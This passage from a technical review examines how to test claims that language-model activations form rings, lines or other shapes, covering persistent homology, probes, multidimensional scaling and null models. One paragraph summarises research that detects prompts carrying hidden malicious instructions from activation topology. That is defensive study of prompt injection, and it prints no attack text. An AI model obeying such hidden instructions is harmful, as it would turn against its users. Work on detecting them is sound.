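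On a noisy circle in 50 dimensions, persistent homology with ordinary distances failed to detect the loop at noise of about 0.2 per coordinate, but it still detected the loop with either spectral distance. The spectral distances also performed best across six datasets of gene activity in single cells, where biologists already knew which cycles to expect. In malaria parasites, for example, persistent homology with either spectral distance detected the two known cycles, one for replication in the blood and one for transmission between mosquitoes and humans.

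These results make spectral distances a sensible default for noisy activations. However, diffusion distance did poorly on a sparsely sampled torus, and both methods eventually fail as the number of dimensions grows. Damrich and colleagues have not proved that spectral distances overcome the noise, and they tested only data whose shape they already knew. On the real datasets, some highly persistent loops were probably wrong, so they advise checking which points a loop passes through.

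### Tests of significance

A long lifetime is only meaningful in comparison with what chance would produce. Fasy, Lecci and colleagues (2014), in *Confidence sets for persistence diagrams*, use the stability theorem to draw a band along the diagonal. Loops inside the band are consistent with noise. One version of their method works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data.
2. For each subsample, find the point in the full data that is farthest from it, and record that distance.
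3. Take the 95th percentile of these distances and double it to get $c$.
4. Count a loop as significant only if its lifetime is more than $2c$, where births and deaths are radii of balls around the points (half the edge threshold).

The idea is that if random subsamples cover the data closely, the data probably cover the underlying shape closely too. The method requires a dense sample. With only the seven points, leaving out one day gives a distance of 0.868, so the loop's lifetime would have to exceed 3.47. Its actual lifetime, measured in radii, is 0.54.

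The guarantee also assumes that the points lie exactly on a smooth closed surface or curve, with no noise. Fasy and colleagues offer an alternative for data with noise and outliers, but it requires estimating the density of the points, which is not realistic in thousands of dimensions. Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, object that the band is coarse because it applies to the whole diagram rather than to individual loops.

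Their own test gives each loop a p-value. In *A universal null-distribution for topological data analysis* (2023), they studied the ratio $q$ of death to birth in many kinds of random data. After one transformation, the ratios always seemed to follow the same distribution. For a Vietoris–Rips complex, the transformation is

$$\ell = \ln\ln q - \overline{\ln\ln q} - 0.577 ,$$

where the bar means the average over all loops in the diagram. The p-value is $\exp(-e^{\ell})$. This simplifies to

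$$p = q^{-0.56/G},$$

where $G$ is the geometric mean of $\ln q$ over all the loops. The test therefore judges each loop against the others in the same diagram.

Suppose a diagram has 100 loops and $G = 0.05$, so a typical loop dies at about 1.05 times its birth. To allow for testing 100 loops, Bobrowski and Skraba would require a p-value below 0.05/100, which here means a death-to-birth ratio above 1.97. The clean weekday ring, with a ratio of 2.25, has a p-value of about 0.0001 and passes. A loop with the noisy ring's ratio of 1.07 has a p-value of 0.47. If a diagram contains only one loop, its p-value is always 0.57, whatever its shape, so this method can't test seven centroids.

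The universal distribution is still a conjecture, but Bobrowski and Skraba support it with a wide range of experiments, including one on 384-dimensional embeddings of the sentences in a book. They note that it fails for evenly spaced points. For activations, the more important limit is that the test only compares a loop with accidental gaps in a random cloud of points. Five unrelated features that superposition has arranged in a pentagon could easily pass.

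### A torus in the brain

The most convincing use of persistent homology on a neural code comes from neuroscience. Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of several locations that form a hexagonal grid. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded six groups of 65 to 149 such cells in three rats. They reduced the activity to six principal components and 1,200 moments in time, and found the features of a torus, the surface of a doughnut: one connected piece, two long-lived loops and one cavity. These features outlasted any in 1,000 shuffled datasets, made by shifting each cell's activity in time by a random amount. Because other shapes can have the same barcode, they also used the two loops to assign each moment a position on the torus, and found that individual cells fired at particular positions. The cells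 kept these positions when the rats moved from an open box to a wheel-shaped track. The torus also appeared in five of the six groups during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, so it did not depend on what the rats were seeing. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* also reports a torus in mice, using two different recording methods. The cause of the torus is still under study, and Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, found that oscillations in neural activity play a key role in making it appear.

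### A search for rings in GPT-2

In the blog post *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology*, Setlur tried to automate the search for rings in GPT-2. Like Engels and colleagues, Setlur clustered latents by decoder direction and rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time. Setlur then used persistent homology instead of inspecting plots, which is slow and can miss structure outside the first few components.

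For each cluster, Setlur kept the first 20 principal components of the rebuilt activations and computed two ring scores, borrowed from research on gene activity. Both are high if one loop stands out from the rest. The diameter score uses lifetimes and divides by the size of the point cloud, so spreading the points out doesn't raise it. The ratio score uses death-to-birth ratios.

Setlur then compared each cluster's scores with those of other clusters to get what the post calls nominal p-values. Every p-value in the results is a multiple of 1/201, which suggests that the comparison group contained 200 clusters. These p-values are ranks, so about 50 of the 1,000 spectral clusters would fall below 0.05 on each score whether none or all of them contained a ring. A null model should lack the structure being tested for, and nobody knows whether the other clusters lack it.

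The significant clusters were mostly meaningless. Cluster 426 had a p-value of 0.005 on the diameter score and 0.045 on the ratio score, but its plots showed several small loops rather than one large ring. Its latents responded to fragments such as the "E" at the start of "EUROPEAN J" or "Ein Mäd". Setlur asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a common theme and got "Truncated text beginnings". Most of the other clusters in the table were similar. A different clustering method gave three clusters with ratio scores of about 2 but diameter scores that rounded to 0.0000, which suggests tiny loops in large point clouds.

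Setlur also searched for clusters whose top tokens, or the text around them, mentioned dates and times. None had weekday or month names as its tokens. The closest match, cluster 848, included a latent for commas in dates, as in "Sent: Tuesday, April 03, 2001", and another for numbers in legal citations.

Setlur calls the results "less than stellar" and blames the earlier steps of the search more than persistent homology. The search used only a million tokens, and the top tokens of many latents overlapped heavily, which may be a sign of too little data. Setlur also suspects that using an existing SAE contributed, but Engels and colleagues also used an existing one for GPT-2 and trained their own only for Mistral 7B. Setlur describes the activations as coming from an MLP layer, which may just be loose wording, whereas the original circles came from the residual stream.

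The earlier steps may have gone wrong, because the calendar rings did not appear in any of Setlur's plots either. A ring score can't detect a ring that is missing from the reconstructions, so the experiment is weak evidence against the method. Running the same scores on the original weekday reconstruction would be a much better test. High-dimensional noise probably did not cause the failure, since activations rebuilt from about two dozen latents span at most about two dozen dimensions.

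Even with the right cluster, the scores might miss GPT-2's weekdays because the weekday cloud is a cone. If the weakest tokens have a quarter of the intensity of the strongest, they form a ring a quarter of the size, and the hole closes when that inner ring does. The loop's lifetime is then a quarter as long, which lowers the diameter score. The ratio score can still detect the loop unless the inner ring is so small that noise fills it. Dividing each activation by its distance from the cone's tip before looking for loops would avoid this problem but amplify noise in the weakest tokens.

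### Barcodes as summary statistics

Most other work on language models uses barcodes to compare sets of activations, without claiming that the activations form a particular shape. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) compared activations for ordinary prompts with activations for prompts containing hidden malicious instructions, in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they drew 64 samples of each kind, with 4,096 activations per sample, and summarized each sample's barcode with 41 statistics, such as the number of loops and their average lifetime. The malicious prompts gave fewer loops, which formed at larger distances and lasted longer.

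A simple classifier using these statistics separated the two kinds of sample perfectly in all five layers shown for Mistral 7B. However, each barcode pools thousands of activations, which makes separation easier, and a linear classifier given one activation at a time was right 99.5% of the time in the first layer and 100% in the other four. The most informative statistic was the average threshold at which separate pieces join up, which measures how spread out the points are, not whether they form loops. Fay and colleagues argue that barcodes complement linear methods by describing how the two sets differ. That seems fair, but none of their statistics identifies a circle or shows what a loop represents.

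*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies persistent homology to written reasoning. The researchers turn each step of a model's reasoning into a vector and look for loops among the steps. On a set of school mathematics problems, reasoning in a single chain gave an average of 0.08 loops and 67% accuracy, while reasoning in a branching graph gave 0.70 loops and 79% accuracy. But the researchers add a code for each step's position to its vector, and the code depends on whether the reasoning is a chain, a tree or a graph, so some of the difference in loops may come from the code rather than the content of the reasoning.

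Showing that a group of activations forms a ring of weekdays would require going further than either study, as Gardner and colleagues did. The barcode alone is not enough, because it would be identical if the names of the days were scrambled. Persistent cohomology, a variant with the same barcode, can assign each point an angle around a loop. A researcher could then check whether the angles put the days in calendar order, whether the loop reappears in new text, and whether it persists longer than loops in suitably shuffled data.

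### Computing cost

The number of dimensions has little effect on the computing cost, because the method needs only a table of distances. For 4,096 activations in 4,096 dimensions, the table takes about 34 billion multiplications, which is a matter of seconds. The number of points matters much more:

| Points | Edges | Triangles | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 719,400 | 287 million | 86 billion |
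| 4,096 | 8.4 million | 11.4 billion | 11.7 trillion |
| 15,000 | 112 million | 562 billion | 2,109 trillion |

Finding loops involves the edges and triangles, and finding cavities also involves the groups of four points. Programs such as Ripser avoid storing most of these, but according to Damrich and colleagues, the worst-case computation for $n$ points grows as $n^6$ for loops and $n^9$ for cavities. Doubling the number of points could therefore multiply the work by 64 for loops and 512 for cavities. This is why Gardner and colleagues selected 15,000 moments from their recordings and then thinned them to 1,200. Their comparison with shuffled data also repeated the whole calculation 1,000 times.

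Stopping early can avoid much of the computation, because once a loop has lasted long enough to be significant, its exact death doesn't matter. Bobrowski and Skraba used this shortcut on 50,000 points from a torus and needed about 80% fewer edges.

### Shapes without holes

Persistent homology can't distinguish between shapes that have no holes. It gives the same result for a straight line, a gentle arc, a flat disc, a bowl and a filled triangle, because each can shrink to a point without tearing. It therefore can't identify many of the candidates that other methods have proposed, including temperature as a line, colors as a curved bowl, and uncertainty among three alternatives as a triangle. It would also miss a patch of latitude and longitude.

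Arcs are a partial exception. If points densely cover more than two thirds of a circle, the ends join before the middle fills, and the method detects a loop. For a 300° arc of radius 1, the loop appears at scale 1 and disappears at 1.732. Years arranged in a strongly curved horseshoe could therefore register as a ring. A late birth is a clue that the shape is an arc, because the loop in a densely sampled closed ring would appear at a much smaller scale.

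A loop doesn't show that a feature is irreducible either. A circle combined with an independent third coordinate forms a cylinder, which has a loop but is separable. Two independent circles in perpendicular planes form a torus, which has two loops and a cavity but is also separable.

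## Fitting a proposed shape to labelled activations

Persistent homology does not use labels. When researchers know what each activation represents, such as a date or a temperature, they can test a particular shape directly. They propose a shape, fit a linear map that sends each activation to its place on the shape, and measure the error on activations left out of the fit. This takes little compute and gives a clear score, but a linear map with enough input dimensions can fit a circle to almost any set of labelled activations. The result is weak evidence unless researchers leave out all activations for some values of the variable, not just some of the prompts.

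### The circular probe

Engels and colleagues fitted circles to activations from their 49 weekday questions, and from 144 similar questions about months. They first reduced the activations $x_j$ to their top five principal components, $Vx_j$. They then looked for the matrix $P$ that minimizes

$$\sum_j \Big\lVert P\,V x_j-\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha_j}{7},\;\sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha_j}{7}\big)\Big\rVert^2 ,$$

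where $\alpha_j$ is the number of the weekday in prompt $j$. For months, 12 replaces 7. This is ordinary least squares with two outputs, and $P$ contains only ten numbers. Without the reduction to five components, a map from thousands of dimensions could send 49 activations to any 49 points at all.

The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the target coordinates that the map reproduces. Engels and colleagues mainly used the probe to choose a plane for interventions, which provide stronger evidence than the fit. For weekdays, the fit alone is weak evidence because five components are still a lot for only seven days.

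### Seven days fit a circle in almost any order

Suppose that the seven weekday centroids are in general position, so that they span six dimensions. The target circle's cosine coordinates form a list of seven numbers, one per day, that add up to zero, and so do its sine coordinates. All such lists form a six-dimensional space. Each principal component also gives one of these lists, its centered value at each centroid, and the lists from all six components span the space. Least squares can reproduce any target in that span, so the map fits the circle exactly, whatever order the days are in.

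With five components inside the centroids' span, one direction is missing. Write it as a list $n$ of length 1, and write $c$ and $s$ for the cosine and sine lists, which are perpendicular and each have squared length 7/2. The fit is then

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{(n\cdot c)^2+(n\cdot s)^2}{7}.$$

Randomly assigning the day names to the centroids favors no direction in the six-dimensional space, so $(n\cdot c)^2$ averages a sixth of the squared length of $c$, and the same holds for $s$. The expected $R^2$ for a circle in random order is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. It is at least 1/2 in any order, because the missing direction can remove at most one of the two coordinates.

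For $q$ components and $N$ values of the variable, the same argument gives an expected $R^2$ of $q/(N-1)$:

| Variable | Values | Two components | Five components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Months | 12 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Years of a century | 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Days of the year | 365 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

The expected $R^2$ may be lower on real prompts. In "two days from Monday", the number comes before the weekday, so some of the five components may vary with the number instead of the day. If only three of them separated the days, the expected $R^2$ would be 3/6. Engels and colleagues also fitted a circle within the plane they had found by clustering SAE latents. This is a much better test, because the plane has only two dimensions and they found it without using the labels.

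### Holding out values of the variable

Holding out some of the prompts does not solve this problem. Each weekday appears in seven of the 49 prompts, so if one prompt per day is held out, the probe is still fitted to the other six and will map the seventh to nearly the same point as them. Apart from noise, a circle with the weekdays in random order would still have an $R^2$ near 0.83.

Leaving out every prompt about one day is a real test, because the probe then has to predict where that day belongs. If the days form a flat heptagon, the other six determine the map, and it puts the missing day in exactly the right place. Now suppose instead that the seven centroids are all equally far apart, as unrelated categories might be. A map using all six dimensions fits any six of them perfectly. But the seventh is equally far from the other six, so the smallest map that fits them sends it to the average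 of their targets. Since the seven targets add up to zero, this average is the correct position multiplied by −1/6:

| Centroids | $R^2$ with every day in the fit | $R^2$ for days left out |
|---|---|---|
| Flat heptagon in calendar order | 1 | 1 |
| Seven equidistant points, in any order | 1 | −0.36 |

A noisy heptagon can also fail this test if the probe has too many components, because five components and a constant can fit any six centroids exactly. Using two or three components, or penalizing large coefficients, reduces this risk.

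Numbers are easier to test in this way because there are so many of them. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied the input embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999. There is only one vector for each integer, so any held-out vector is also a held-out value. Their sinusoidal probe gives integer $i$ the score

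$$(W_{\text{out}}\,s_i)\cdot(W_{\text{in}}\,x),$$

where $s_i$ is a fixed list of sines and cosines of $i$, and training sets the two matrices $W$. The probe chooses the integer with the highest score. Because the waves are fixed in advance, it can recognize a number it has never seen.

Kadlčík and colleagues divided the integers into 20 groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the others. In nearly all the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, the sinusoidal probe found the exact integer almost every time, and it consistently did better than probes that assumed a line, a logarithmic scale or binary digits. It did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, even though that model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, so the test was able to show that the assumed shape was wrong for that model. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the approach to numbers in ordinary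 sentences, also with different numbers in the training and test sets, and finds that sinusoidal probes are again the most accurate.

Individual activations need testing as well as centroids. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained several kinds of language model on the same text and examined their number embeddings. A Fourier transform showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in all of them, and also in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text. They then trained linear probes to identify a number's last digit and tested them on held-out numbers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer but was at chance for an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger.

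This happens because the strength of the wave depends only on how far apart the averages for numbers ending in 0, in 1 and so on are. In the LSTM, numbers within each group varied so much along the directions that separate the averages that the groups overlapped. A ring of centroids could be just as misleading if individual activations are too scattered for later layers to recover their positions on the ring.

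### A smooth open line also fits a circle

Holding out values exposes a probe that has memorized its categories, but not one that takes advantage of smoothness. For an open line in which every step goes in a new direction, the principal components are the waves $\cos(\pi kt)$. The target circle has the coordinates $\cos(2\pi t)$ and $\sin(2\pi t)$. The first is exactly the second component. The second is a combination of the odd-numbered components:

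$$\sin(2\pi t)=\frac{8}{\pi}\left[\frac{\cos(\pi t)}{3}-\frac{\cos(3\pi t)}{5}-\frac{\cos(5\pi t)}{21}-\dots\right].$$

The first and third components reproduce 98% of its variance, so a circular probe that uses only three components has an $R^2$ of 0.99 on a line, even though the line never closes. Testing the probe on held-out values hardly changes this, because the map can interpolate between their neighbors.

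The fitted circle has a gap of 0.68 between its two ends, about a third of the diameter, but a few noisy points could easily hide it. For years or temperatures, a good circular fit is therefore little evidence of a cycle.

### Supervised multidimensional scaling

Fitting several shapes to the same activations at least shows whether a circle does better than the alternatives. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, describe a general way to do this. The researcher specifies a shape by giving the distance $d(y_i,y_j)$ that it implies between any two labels. The method then looks for a linear map $W$ into three dimensions that minimizes

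$$\sum_{i<j}\Big(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2-d(y_i,y_j)^2\Big)^2 .$$

Minimizing this directly takes a lot of computation, so Tiblias and colleagues approximate it in two steps. Classical multidimensional scaling turns the table of ideal distances into ideal coordinates, and a regression with a small penalty on large coefficients maps the activations to those coordinates. With circular distances, the method is a circular probe that uses a penalty in place of PCA.

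The score comes from held-out activations. Stress is the squared error in their distances, relative to the ideal distances:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\lVert Wx_i-Wx_j\rVert-d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}.$$

Tiblias and colleagues report the stress $S$ as $-\log S$, so higher scores are better. A score of 2.5 means a stress of 0.08. Only held-out scores are informative, because Llama 3.2 3B's activations have 3,072 entries each and each fit uses at most 500 activations. Without the penalty, the map could therefore fit any labels perfectly.

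Scores for different shapes do not start from the same level. Suppose the map has learned nothing and puts each activation at a random position on the proposed shape. The expected stress is then about $2-2\,\mathbb{E}[d]^2/\mathbb{E}[d^2]$, which is lower for shapes whose distances vary less. In the table, $\delta$ is the difference between two labels on a scale from 0 to 1, and the labels are evenly spread:

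| Shape | Ideal distance | Score for random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Line | $\delta$ | 0.41 |
| Semicircle | $2\sin(\pi\delta/2)$ | 0.58 |
| Four equal clusters | 0 within a cluster, 1 between clusters | 0.69 |
| Circle | $2\sin(\pi\min(\delta,1-\delta))$ | 0.97 |
| Sphere | straight-line distance | 1.50 |

When Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the dates, the circle scored between 0.81 and 1.00, close to the value in the table. They also tried logarithmic versions of the line and the semicircle, and a "discrete circle" in which distance is the number of steps around a ring.

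### Results by task

The prompts each describe three people and end with a question about them, such as who took a bus first. For five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the best-scoring shapes were:

| Variable | Best shape | Score | Accuracy of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | circle | 2.5 to 3.3 | 36% to 93% |
| Season of a date | clusters | 6.0 to 8.5 | 26% to 83% |
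| Warm or cold month | clusters or log semicircle | 6.0 to 7.5 | 25% to 82% |
| Duration | log line | 2.8 to 3.4 | 9% to 62% |
| Year of a historical event | semicircle | 2.0 to 2.6 | 18% to 58% |
| How often something happens | log line | 3.7 to 3.9 | 14% to 60% |
| Time of day | circle, or semicircle in one model | 1.1 to 1.5 | 7% to 53% |
| Part of the day | clusters | 6.2 to 8.8 | 29% to 73% |

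It is impressive that models from three families agree so closely. But the winning shape often beat its rivals by very little. These are the scores for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over 500 resamplings of the data:

| Shape | Date | Year | Season | Warm or cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.85 | 1.81 | 6.31 | 6.31 |
| Log line | 1.23 | 1.74 | 6.23 | 6.31 |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 1.99 | 6.55 | 6.31 |
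| Log semicircle | 1.96 | 1.92 | 6.43 | 6.31 |
| Circle | 2.27 | 1.71 | 6.52 | 0 |
| Discrete circle | 2.21 | 1.78 | 2.92 | 6.31 |
| Clusters | 0.46 | 0.58 | 6.85 | 6.31 |

Dates fit a semicircle nearly as well as a circle, although a semicircle puts 31 December as far as possible from 1 January. Each shape has its own linear map, so the activations may well contain enough information for both. An open arc would also make sense for this task, because deciding who took the bus first seems to require only the order of the dates within a year. For years, the semicircle scores 0.18 higher than the line, but the gap is about the same for random positions, so I don't think it is much evidence that the years are curved.

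The last two columns show the overfitting problem again. Tiblias and colleagues point out that any shape can fit two clusters, since two points have no order. Six of the seven shapes tie exactly, and the circle scores zero only because it places labels 0 and 1 at the same point. Four seasons span at most three dimensions, so a line, a circle and a set of clusters can all fit them almost perfectly. The discrete circle can't, because no four points have a distance of 1 between neighbors and 2 between opposites. The method's coordinates for it would score 2.86 even with perfect activations, and every model scored between 2.8 and 3.1, so its low score reflects the shape's definition more than the models.

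Tiblias and colleagues used significance tests to compare shapes with close scores. They divided the prompts into ten parts, tested each part with a map fitted to the other nine, and repeated this five times. They then used the Friedman test, which ranks the shapes within each set of scores, to check whether the average ranks differed more than expected by chance. If they did, the researchers used the Nemenyi test to compare the shapes in pairs. In most tasks, the top-ranked shape was not significantly better than those ranked second to fourth.

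The researchers then resampled the data 500 times and repeated the tests, which gave a significant winner for every task except warm or cold months. However, the critical difference in the Nemenyi test, which is the gap in average rank needed for significance, shrinks as the number of sets of scores grows. With seven shapes, it is about 1.27 for 50 sets but only 0.40 for 500. The resamples all reuse the same activations, so they are not independent, and with enough of them even a trivial difference would become significant.

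The test set also held out prompts rather than label values. With four seasons, every label in the test data is also in the training data. With 450 training prompts and dates drawn uniformly from 365, about 29% of test prompts would have a new date, and nearly all of those dates would be close to one in the training data.

Adding noise to Llama 3.2 3B's first-layer activations lowered accuracy, even when the researchers confined the noise to a two-dimensional subspace that the method had found. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model depends on the information in the subspace, but it doesn't confirm the proposed shape, because noise would also have lowered accuracy if the activations formed a line or a set of clusters.

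They also found that accuracy was higher where the shapes fit better, with a rank correlation of 0.51 across tasks in the three models that did better than chance. This correlation could largely reflect differences between tasks, because the clusters score above 6 almost by construction and these models also happened to do fairly well on the questions that produce them.

### Comparing distances along the curve

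A probe's linear map may discard most of a feature's shape, and the probe tests only what remains. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, show that Mistral's weekday and month rings also bend through a third component, which a plot of the first two does not show. They propose testing whether distances along the curve match distances in the concept.

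The test follows from an assumption about cosine similarity. Scale all the activations to length 1, and suppose that for two nearby values at distance $d$ in the concept, the cosine similarity is $g(d^2)$ for some smooth decreasing function $g$ with $g(0)=1$. The squared distance between the two activations is then

$$2-2g(d^2)\approx -2g'(0)\,d^2 ,$$

so each short step along the curve has length $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\,d$. Adding up the steps shows that the length of any path on the curve is proportional to the length of the matching path in the concept, however the curve bends.

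To estimate lengths along the curve, Modell and colleagues link each activation to its nearest neighbors and find the shortest route between each pair. In GPT-2, the years of the 20th century fell in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But the distances did not match the number of years between dates, because recent years were too far apart. Replacing each year with $\log(2019-\text{year})$ gave a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the curve and distances on the new scale. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

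The choice of 2019, the year GPT-2 came out, is sensible, but the researchers turned to the logarithmic scale after the plain one failed. A test on another model with a different release date would be more convincing. For text embeddings of calendar dates, distances around a circle gave a correlation of 0.97. The evidence for a circle of colors was weaker. Both required a projection onto the first few principal components.

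An advantage of this test is that it uses no regression that could bend the data into the proposed shape. Its main weakness is that a single link between distant parts of the curve can act as a shortcut and ruin the estimated distances. Modell and colleagues say that researchers often have to remove such links by hand, which requires judgment about which links are wrong. Any evenly spaced smooth order should also produce a high correlation. On the open line whose steps all go in new directions, routes through near neighbors have lengths proportional to the separation between labels, so the correlation would be close to 1.

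### Learning the shape from the labels

The Manifold Probe, which Modell introduced in May 2026, does not require a proposed shape. A circular probe fixes the functions of the label that it tries to predict, a cosine and a sine. The Manifold Probe instead searches for whichever functions of the label are easiest to predict. For a label $z$ and an activation $x$, it chooses a function $f$, a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimize

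$$\sum_i\big(f(z_i)-w\cdot x_i-b\big)^2+\lambda_w\lVert w\rVert^2+\lambda_f\int f''(z)^2\,dz .$$

The function $f$ must have mean 0 and variance 1, which rules out the trivial answer $f=0$. The last term penalizes functions that bend sharply, so the probe can't just memorize a separate value for every label. The probe then finds the next best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

A second regression finds the direction $u_k$ in which the activations vary with each function $f_k$. The estimated manifold is

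$$\hat\phi(z)=f_1(z)\,u_1+f_2(z)\,u_2+\dots$$

Under Modell's independence assumption, the average activation for each label differs from the true curve only by a constant, so the functions one can read linearly from the activations are the coordinates of the curve.

Modell tried the probe on Llama 2 7B with the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, fitting it to half of them and testing it on the rest. The most predictable function was nearly the year itself, which earlier work had found with ordinary linear probes. But the activations also contained other functions of the year. The top five, rotated to make them easier to read, roughly separated the decades, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44 on the test titles. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the rotated functions picked out individual states. One function of location was easier to predict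 than either latitude or longitude, so testing only those two would have missed the best-represented feature.

Modell then added points from the estimated time curve to the activations for 1,400 titles and asked the model for the release year. Doing this in the first half of the network made years close to the target more likely than in the unmodified model, although the effect varied a lot with the layer and the target year. This shows that the curve's subspace affects the answer, but a comparison with steps along a straight line would better test whether the bends matter.

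The probe does not require choosing from a short list of shapes, which makes it a clear improvement where enough data exist. For calendar dates, for example, one could fit it without assuming a cycle and check whether the two ends of the curve meet. But its penalty on bending favors smooth waves, so a plot of the learned functions may look much like PCA of smooth data. The independence assumption is also doubtful for songs and films. If jazz records are more common in the 1950s, part of the learned time curve may represent jazz.

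### Poor lists of shapes and prompts that impose an order

Comparing shapes always ranks one first, even if none of them is right. For time of day, the circle came first in most models with a score between 1.1 and 1.5, but random positions on a circle would score about 1. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the method found no well-organized shape at the end of the time-of-day prompts, although there was a clear circle at the token for the time itself. A ranking should therefore come with a measure of absolute fit, such as the accuracy on unseen integers used by Kadlčík and colleagues, which can be low for every proposed shape.

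Which shape wins can also depend heavily on the list. For questions about cities, a sphere scored 2.1 to 2.3 in three models, and a flat map scored 1.8 to 1.9. Models may well represent the Earth as round, but the scoring also favors the sphere. If the cities were spread evenly over the globe, random positions would score 1.50 on a sphere and only about 0.7 on a flat map.

The prompts can create the order that the probe then finds. When questions about dates, seasons and warm months follow the same three sentences, the activations at the end of the prompt fit a circle for the date question and clusters for the other two, so the shape depends partly on the question. The durations in the prompts, such as days, weeks, months and years, were roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, which Tiblias and colleagues say may explain why a logarithmic line fitted best. Engels and colleagues' prompts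 begin "Let's do some day of the week math", which could easily encourage a model to put the days in order. Fitting a probe on one kind of prompt and testing it on ordinary text would help to rule out this effect.

A good fit also doesn't show that a feature is irreducible. Tiblias and colleagues fitted a plane to activations from prompts that gave both a starting date and a duration, and the fit scored far better than it did with shuffled labels. But they had sampled the two quantities separately, so the plane probably combines two independent features.

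### Cost in prompts and fits

Fitting is cheap compared with training an SAE. Most of the work is in writing prompts with known labels and collecting the activations:

| Method | Labelled examples | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Circular probe | 49 prompts for weekdays, 144 for months | one small regression per layer |
| Supervised multidimensional scaling | about 2,000 to 3,000 prompts per task, at most 500 activations per fit | over 60,000 fits, each with a direct solution |
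| Sinusoidal probe | 1,000 number embeddings per model | several hundred GPU hours for the whole study |
| Manifold Probe | 17,381 places and 29,503 titles | about 100 GPU hours for the steering experiment alone |

Modell expects the Manifold Probe to need tens of thousands of examples for the largest current models, unless researchers first reduce the activations with PCA. Researchers can test a probe for weekdays on only seven held-out days, however many prompts they write, but can test one for the integers up to 999 on a thousand held-out numbers.

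## Null models and corrections for searching widely

With only seven days, a ring could fall in calendar order by chance. To judge how likely that is, researchers need a null model, which generates data that lack the claimed structure but share the real data's simpler properties. They run the same analysis on many such datasets, and the p-value is the fraction that give a result at least as good. If the ring was found by searching a thousand clusters, calendar order is weak evidence for the weekdays but still strong evidence for the months. Testing the other parts of a claim about shape requires other null models.

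### What a null model keeps and destroys

A useful null model destroys the claimed structure and keeps everything else that could produce the same picture. If it keeps too little, almost any data will beat it. If it keeps too much, it contains the claimed structure itself and nothing can beat it. The main kinds, roughly from the loosest to the strictest, are:

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | What beating it rules out |
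|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | every activation | the link between labels and positions | an accidental order |
| Gaussian data with the same covariance | the mean and the variance in every direction | clusters, holes and order | shapes found in a featureless cloud |
| Smooth surrogates | the way similarity falls with separation | any further regularity | waves due to smoothness alone |
| Random groups of latents | the SAE, the group's size and how often its latents fire | any relation between the latents | shapes due to the reconstruction step |
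| Unrelated word lists | the trained network and the whole analysis | the meaning that predicts the shape | shapes that any list of words would give |
| Untrained networks | the text and the architecture | everything the network learned | shapes that need no training |

The ranking is only rough, because a candidate can beat a strict null model and fail a loose one. For example, a trained network might arrange the weekdays in a ring that no untrained network has, but their order around the ring might match the calendar no better than shuffled labels would.

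Gaussian data are a weak null model because a Gaussian cloud has a separability index of zero, which seven clumps of unrelated tokens exceed as easily as a ring of weekdays does. Shuffled labels are also a weak null model for an ordered variable such as the year. Any smooth representation fits the true order better than a random one, and smoothness alone produces arcs and waves in a PCA plot. A random walk is a fairer comparison because it is smooth but has no further structure.

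Random groups of latents need to match the candidate in how often their latents fire, because the estimated separability index is too high for groups that fire rarely. Random groups can also pass purely geometric tests, as three of Levinson's random groups did when the target was a triangle or a tetrahedron.

Word lists unrelated to the weekdays, such as seven vegetables or seven surnames about as common as the weekday names, can show how often seven words look like a heptagon in the best-fitting plane. They can't test order because they have no natural order.

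### Surrogates that keep three sets of covariances

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, asked whether published patterns in the joint activity of many neurons were only byproducts of simpler facts: activity changes smoothly over time, neurons are correlated with one another, and similar experimental conditions give similar responses. The data form a three-way table of times, neurons and conditions. The obvious control, shuffling the conditions separately for each neuron, also destroys the correlations between neurons, so a pattern that depends only on those correlations would look significant.

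Their main method, tensor maximum entropy, generates random tables that keep the means and covariances across times, across neurons and across conditions, and are otherwise as random as possible. Under these constraints the most random distribution is a Gaussian. Each surrogate is a sum of patterns, and each pattern is the product of one eigenvector for times, one for neurons and one for conditions. The strengths of the patterns are independent, with variances

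$$v_{ijk}=\frac{1}{a_i+b_j+c_k}.$$

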